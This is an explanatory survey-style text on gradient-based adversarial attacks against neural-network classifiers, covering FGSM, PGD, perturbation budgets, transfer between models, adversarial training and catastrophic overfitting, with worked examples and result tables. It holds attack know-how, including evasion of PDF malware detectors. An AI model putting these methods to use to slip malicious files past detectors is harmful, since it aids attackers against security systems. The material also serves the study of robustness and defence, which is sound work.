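# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks and why they transfer poorly across defences

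## Adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, in which the network VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. In the altered copy, no pixel value has changed by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The copy looks the same to a person, but the network puts it in another class.

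A gradient-based attack computes how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel (the gradient), then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. This works nearly every time against an undefended classifier. It is much less reliable when the attacker tries the altered image on a different model from the one used to compute the gradients, or runs the same procedure against a model built to resist attack. Researchers call both cases poor transfer, though the causes differ.

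Most of the evidence comes from three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with 1,000 classes. The collections get harder to classify in that order. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) starts from standard networks that correctly classify 99.3% of MNIST, 95% of CIFAR-10 and 78.0% of ImageNet test images.

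### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Attack papers usually rescale these numbers from 0–255 to 0–1. The network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and its answer, c(x), is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

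The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x when the true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6.

Training and attack both follow the gradient of this loss, but they vary different things. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights θ:

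minimise over θ: the average of L(x, y) across the training set

The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image by adding a perturbation δ:

maximise over δ: L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

The attacker's gradient has one entry for each number in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes this one, so anyone who has the weights can obtain it with little computation.

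### The perturbation budget

Take an image x that the network classifies correctly as y. An adversarial example is an image x′ = x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ y

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ under a chosen norm, so it has to be stated together with that norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 of 255 steps, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²), which combines the changes to all values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one value by 127 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by a little over 2 steps each. Moving all of them by 8 steps would give an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Each budget allows perturbations that the other rules out,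 which is one reason a defence can hold under one norm and fail under the other.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, fixed the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the picture's true label should not change.

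Few real attackers would care about such a limit. A malware author, for example, needs the altered program to keep working, but its distance from the original hardly matters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited. They defend it as precise enough to test, and argue that a model which fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that 8/255 is too generous. It reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all the images produced at that budget by AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of four attacks. But AutoAttack tries only to change the classifier's answer, not to evade a detector, and attackers who try to do both have often succeeded. *Laundering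 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recalls that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods. The 2021 critique is therefore a fair warning against using benchmark scores to predict real break-ins, but it does little to undermine them as measurements of the classifier.

### The first gradient attacks

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They did not fix a budget. They looked for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give a wrong label l of their choosing, while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Since that problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum instead,

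c·|r| + L(x + r, l)

where r is the change and c a positive weight, and searched over c for a value at which the network answered l. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that builds up an estimate of curvature from successive gradients.

The attack succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled the altered copies of a set of assorted photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for people to read, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers were also vulnerable, so depth was not the cause.

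The team was more surprised that the altered images sometimes worked on networks that had not been used to make them. They split the MNIST training set into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Then they made adversarial examples using A and fed them to B and C.

| Test images given to the networks | Error of B | Error of C |
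|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples made on A, distortion about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same examples, amplified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The paper's summary, that a relatively large fraction of examples carries over, overstates the result in the first row. Network C already misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test images, so the smallest changes that fooled network A raised C's error rate by less than four percentage points. Only the amplified versions raised it substantially. Transfer occurred from the start, but it depended heavily on the size of the perturbation.

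A second group, working in computer security, developed gradient attacks in the same year. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper whose online copy dates from 2017, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. A detector computes a score g(x) from counts of keywords in the file and flags the file if the score is positive. The attack follows the gradient of g downhill, and if a step goes beyond a set maximum distance from the original file, the attack moves back to the edge of the allowed region. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to get past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws a flat boundary between classes) almost every time.

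Neural networks seemed much more robust in this test because the attack failed to find files that would have fooled them. Far from the decision boundary, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack had a gradient to follow again and many more files evaded detection.

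They also tried an attacker who had no access to the detector's parameters and instead computed gradients on a surrogate model, trained on only 100 files labelled by the real detector. Without the extra term, this attacker was only slightly less likely to evade detection than one with full knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits the work with first showing that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time.

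### Threat models

The two groups gave their attackers different powers, and their results make sense only if those powers are stated. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, since the model must resist every wrong answer rather than just one.

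The budget determines what the attacker may change. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how the defence works. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and gradients, but may be able to query the model and see its scores or only its final labels. An attacker who cannot query the model relies on examples made on a surrogate.

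A defence should be judged under the threat model it claims. If its designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds that limit may show that the claim has little practical use, but not that it is false. Without a stated limit, there would be nothing to test, because an attacker could replace a cat in a picture with a dog. Defenders, in turn, must assume that the attacker knows their method, though they may keep a small replaceable secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle.

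### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share on which it stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers instead run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, often far below the true value.

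The RobustBench documentation on PyPI gives a small example. The model classifies 46 of 50 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. An attack with a budget of 8/255 then makes it misclassify 19 of those 46, which leaves 27 of 50 correct, an estimated robust accuracy of 54%.

The attack success rate for the same run is 41% (19 of 46) if only images that the model originally classified correctly are counted, or 46% (23 of 50) if all wrong answers after the attack are counted, including 4 images that were already wrong. Papers use both conventions. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that rely on surrogates, counts all wrong answers, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. On one defended model in its tables, the simplest attacks score about 40% and several more elaborate ones score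 within a few points of that, although the same attacks range from 36.5% to over 80% on an undefended network. Most of the 40% is probably error that the defended model makes without any attack.

In the PyPI example, a simpler attack with the same budget had left 29 of the same 50 images correctly classified, suggesting a robust accuracy of 58%. The stronger attack lowered this upper bound to 54% on the same model, and the true figure may be lower still.

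The RobustBench leaderboard shows larger corrections of this kind. In a copy from April 2026, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. A lower-ranked defence had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding adversarial examples computed on a related model reduced this to 64.20%.

Robustness is therefore harder to prove than to refute, because a defender has to show that no attack method works, and a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. To refute a claim, an attack must push accuracy clearly below the stated figure within the stated threat model. A claim of 54% robust accuracy, for example, already allows for attacks that succeed on nearly half the images, so fooling one more image does not refute it. Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to adversarial training, a defence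 that trains the network on adversarial examples. Their attacks cut one such model's accuracy to 47% on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that its designers' claims still stood.

### Two senses of transfer

In transfer of examples, the attacker makes an adversarial image on one model and shows it unchanged to another. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 such images on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, using an attack that takes ten small gradient steps within a budget of 16/255. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of them. VGG-16, an older network of a similar convolutional type, misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, misclassified 7.5%.

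An attack method transfers if it still works when the attacker runs it afresh on a new target, using that target's own gradients. A method can transfer well even when the examples it produces do not. In early MNIST experiments, the procedure of Szegedy and colleagues reached a 100% error rate on each of six models when they ran it on that model directly, but the images it made on one of them produced an error rate of just 2% on another.

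A defence can also make an attack fail without removing any adversarial examples. An attack's step size, loss function and number of steps are tuned on the models available at the time, and any of these settings may work badly against a new defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

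## The fast gradient sign method

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for every image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that needs only one gradient per image. They took its success as evidence that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, and they used it to train networks to resist attack. Later work has corrected both the argument and the training method.

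### Deriving the step

Close to an image x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. The attacker cannot alter L(x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits each entry separately, which lets the attacker choose them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the entry adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The altered image is

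x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

with any pixel value that leaves the valid range moved back to its edge. A pixel with hardly any influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one, because the ℓ∞ norm charges nothing extra for it. Under an ℓ2 budget the same reasoning gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and each pixel moves in proportion to its influence.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly. For a deep network, how close it gets depends on how well the straight-line approximation fits the loss.

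### Why random noise does so little

For example, a linear score Σ wᵢxᵢ over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image might have weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the sign perturbation shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every shift raises the score, so the total increase is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

If every input changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of d independent terms is √d times that of a single term, so the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.017. The perturbation that follows the gradient's signs has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms but 55 times the effect.

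That ratio is d/√d, or √d, so it grows with the size of the image. It is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. To match the sign perturbation in the CIFAR-10 example, random noise would have to change each value by about 1.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On the easier task of telling 3s from 7s, FGSM raised logistic regression's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

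A budget of 0.25 is about 64 of 255 steps, eight times the 8/255 that CIFAR-10 papers now allow. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but this ε applies to rescaled pixel values, so it can't be compared with 8/255. The paper also showed that ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, could change how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified a photograph.

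### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear over short distances. An earlier guess was that the networks are so non-linear that small pockets of error lie scattered among the correctly classified images. In a linear model whose weights have average size m, the attack moves the score by εmd. Since ε does not shrink as d grows, many invisible changes can add up to a large one. Designers build deep networks from parts that are easier to train because they are close to linear, such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If deep networks are close enough to linear, an attack designed for a linear model should also damage them, as FGSM does.

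"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports that when a digit was moved along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. This does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The paper also gives results for a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near stored centres. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%.

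Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the premise about dimension. Whether a shift of 0.96 is large enough to matter depends on the score it has to overturn. If every pixel in the CIFAR-10 example were 0.5 away from mid-grey, in the direction of its weight, the score measured from mid-grey would be about 15, and a shift of 0.96 would not overturn it. Adding more pixels of the same kind would increase the score and the shift by the same factor.

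To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

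However, enlarging a digit adds no information, so the experiment does not show that dimension never matters. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows as √d. To first order, FGSM increases the loss by ε times this sum. The growth is slower than the linear argument predicts because standard initialisation makes each weight smaller when there are more inputs, so m falls as d rises.

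Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. Each picture had random noise in its left half, and its right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise. Changing a picture along the classifier's gradient turned its right half grey and then the opposite colour, so a person would also see the picture change class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

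Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a classifier can rely heavily on a direction of low variation without losing accuracy. Suppose that feature a is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while feature b stays within 0.01 of zero for every image. A classifier that uses a + 10b makes no errors, because the second term never exceeds 0.1. But its boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data, and an attacker can change its answer by changing b by about 0.1, whereas fooling a classifier that used only a would take a change of more than 1. In their experiments, weak regularisation (little penalty on large weights) produced strongly tilted boundaries and strong adversarial examples.

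Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, though *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. Tilting also doesn't easily explain adversarial examples that look like natural members of the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that such examples exist and reports that there is still no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples.

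*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested more directly whether networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the paper's method computes exactly where a straight path crosses from one piece to the next. An image and its FGSM version lay in different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper calls this a falsification of the linear explanation. The result does rule out strict linearity, but FGSM needs only that the slopes along the path keep roughly the same signs, which can remain true across many pieces.

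Recent work addresses why networks are sensitive in particular directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a full-sized image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines the two ideas: linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the geometry of the overlap determines which directions they exploit. The most defensible reading of the 2014 argument seems to be that linearity explains why a single gradient step so often works, but not why the network is so sensitive in that direction.

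### Training on one-step examples

FGSM was fast enough to run during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on FGSM versions of them, which they recomputed as the network changed. The maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error at 86% to 90%, as the √d calculation would suggest.

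However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and one step is a weak attack on a large network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255. Making the budget sixteen times larger barely raised the error rate, because the straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. An attack that took many small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, computing a new gradient at each step, succeeded more than 99% of the time.

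They then trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, on one-step examples that aimed at the least likely class. Its accuracy at 8/255 depended almost entirely on the number of steps in the attack:

| Attack at 8/255 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
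| Many steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified images altered by FGSM at 8/255 more accurately than clean images (88.7% versus 76.6%).

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and makes one simple, predictable change to the image, so the network can learn to recognise that change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least likely class in place of the true label (accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at 8/255). It also disappeared when the attack took many steps. They therefore advised against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to notice among its other errors.

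The effect may not depend on knowing the true label, though. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used it. In the networks it studied, the gradients at the clean and altered images had become slightly negatively correlated for small perturbations, so a step that should raise the loss lowers it. On this account, the loss surface has become curved around the training images in a way that makes a single step of the usual length harmless.

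### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because of its cost. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within the budget, needs a new gradient for each step and slows training accordingly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could produce real robustness if each attack started from a random point in the allowed box. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts:

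| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. In the two runs that ended at zero, the networks first became fairly robust, and then their accuracy under PGD suddenly collapsed. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They suspected that plain FGSM fails because it only produces changes of exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on points inside the box.

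In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested that explanation by restricting PGD training to changes of +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so including perturbations from the interior of the box made little difference. They noticed that a random start shortens the average perturbation to about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. A fixed step of that length with no random start gave 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start (both with training stopped early). At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

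A shorter step helps because the straight-line approximation is better over a shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well the approximation holds using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly chosen point nearby. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region. In one run, the collapse came around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so FGSM no longer approximated the worst perturbation well.

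They reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find specific filters responsible. But adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse, though training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. This is good evidence that the loss of local linearity helped cause the collapse and was not merely a symptom of it.

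This does not explain why training moves towards such a network. The data seem to play a part. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) shows that adding to each image a simple pattern that identifies its class can trigger the collapse at budgets where it would not normally occur. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training examples appear on which the attack lowers the loss, the same reversal that the 2017 work on label leaking found. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the training perturbation as a trigger that the network learns to recognise, which is close to what Kurakin and colleagues proposed for label leaking.

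*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why FGSM training does not recover from catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, together with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss differed so little, minimising it did almost nothing to move the weights back. Resetting the weights to their average when robustness dropped prevented lasting collapse in a modified training method, but it did not work for plain FGSM training.

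The collapsed network is a case of gradient masking, because adversarial examples still exist but a short attack can no longer find them by following the network's gradients. A few more steps do not necessarily reveal the problem. In Pan's runs, robust accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the same network.

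## Projected gradient descent and margin losses

An attacker does better with many short steps than with FGSM's single step when the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget. Most evaluations of defences rely on these iterative attacks. Their success depends on the starting point, the number of restarts, and the function the attacker tries to increase.

### From I-FGSM to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with small steps. They called this the basic iterative method, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives its other common name, I-FGSM. It starts with δ = 0 and repeats the update

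δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)))

where α is the step size and the clip moves any entry outside −ε to ε back to the nearest edge. It also keeps every pixel value in its valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255, with ten steps at a budget of 8/255 and twenty at 16/255. This is enough to reach the edge of the box with a few steps to spare.

In a comparison of FGSM and I-FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, FGSM brought accuracy close to zero only near a perturbation budget of 128/255, when people could no longer recognise the images either. Below 48/255, I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM.

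The difference between FGSM and I-FGSM is much larger when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assigned random target classes to ImageNet images and let each attack use whatever ε it needed. FGSM reached the target on 2% of the images and I-FGSM on 99%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established the form that most researchers now call PGD:

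1. Choose a starting δ at random from the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and move every entry of δ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If δ has left the allowed region, return it to the nearest allowed point (the projection).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most successful result.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the clip that I-FGSM uses. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. Mądry and colleagues described the earlier multi-step method as essentially PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents an open-source library of attacks and defences, also treats I-FGSM as ℓ∞ PGD without the random start.

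### A two-input example

Suppose that an image has only two values, that the budget lets δ₁ and δ₂ range from −1 to 1, and that the loss is

L = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂

The gradient of the loss is (1 − 2δ₂, 0.5 − 2δ₁), which equals (1, 0.5) at the origin. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and reaches (1, 1). The loss there is −0.5, below its starting value of 0, because the linear approximation omits the product term, which outweighs the other two terms at (1, 1).

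The maximum, 2.5, is at (1, −1). PGD with a step of 0.25 gets there from the origin in seven steps:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New δ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.375 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.25) | 1.375 |
| 5 | (1.5, −1.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.75 |
| 6 | (2, −1.5) | (1, −0.75) | 2.125 |
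| 7 | (2.5, −1.5) | (1, −1) | 2.5 |

After two steps the gradient's second entry has changed sign, so δ₂ reverses direction, which cannot happen in a one-step attack. From the fifth step onwards, the gradient step would move δ₁ beyond 1, and the projection brings it back.

A different start can give a worse result. At (−0.5, 0.75) the gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), so PGD moves to (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.5. Any small move within the box would lower the loss, so the attack stays there. With very small steps, PGD ends at this corner from every start above the line δ₂ = δ₁ + 0.25, which is about 38% of the box. If the network's answer changed only where the loss exceeded 2, one random start would miss the adversarial example about 38% of the time. Five independent starts would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

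### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues used the attacker's problem to define what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ] across the training set

Adversarial training combines an inner maximisation, which is the attack, with an outer minimisation, which trains the network. In practice, it runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

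Solving the inner problem exactly could guarantee robustness. When a network misclassifies an input, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in the box were below ln 2, the box could not contain an adversarial example. But PGD may not find the highest loss, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness, not proof.

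The results on CIFAR-10 were still a large improvement. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network in three ways and attacked it at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network shows label leaking again. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. It also needed a large network, because the network has to classify every point in a box around each image correctly, not just the image. With a network one-tenth as wide, clean accuracy fell to 79.4% and accuracy under PGD to 43.7%. Some very small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label.

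The method assumes that lowering the loss on the altered images also lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem from optimisation (1967) supports this when the loss is smooth enough and only one perturbation attains the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were not fully smooth and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. They also stated as a corollary that the gradient at any exact maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls.

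*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample in which following this gradient increases the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. This can happen when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both zero, and two perturbations tie with losses 2a + b and b − a. Gradient descent on the first loss lowers a by 2η and b by η, where η is the learning rate. The first loss falls by 5η but the second rises by η, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

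Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method that avoids this error, but found that PGD training works better on networks that use ReLUs and batch normalisation (which rescales values within the network during training). They add that current theory cannot explain why. The case for adversarial training is therefore mainly empirical, and is clearest for the kind of perturbation used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) limits its endorsement in the same way.

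### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

In the two-input example, the result depended on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested how often this happens in real networks. They took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each one, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each example, all the final losses fell within a narrow range. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

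The attack found many separate maxima of similar height in the box. The distances between them were close to those between random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss also dipped along the line from one maximum to another.

From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss (a first-order attack) will find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power.

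The conjecture relies on random starts being representative of the box. If PGD would reach a much higher maximum from a fraction p of all starting points, the chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it is (1 − p)^100,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.003%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about maxima that PGD would reach from a smaller fraction of starts. In high dimensions, the region of starting points that lead to such a maximum need not be narrow. In the 3,072-dimensional box around a CIFAR-10 image, a smaller box 99% as wide in every direction occupies less than one ten-trillionth of the volume.

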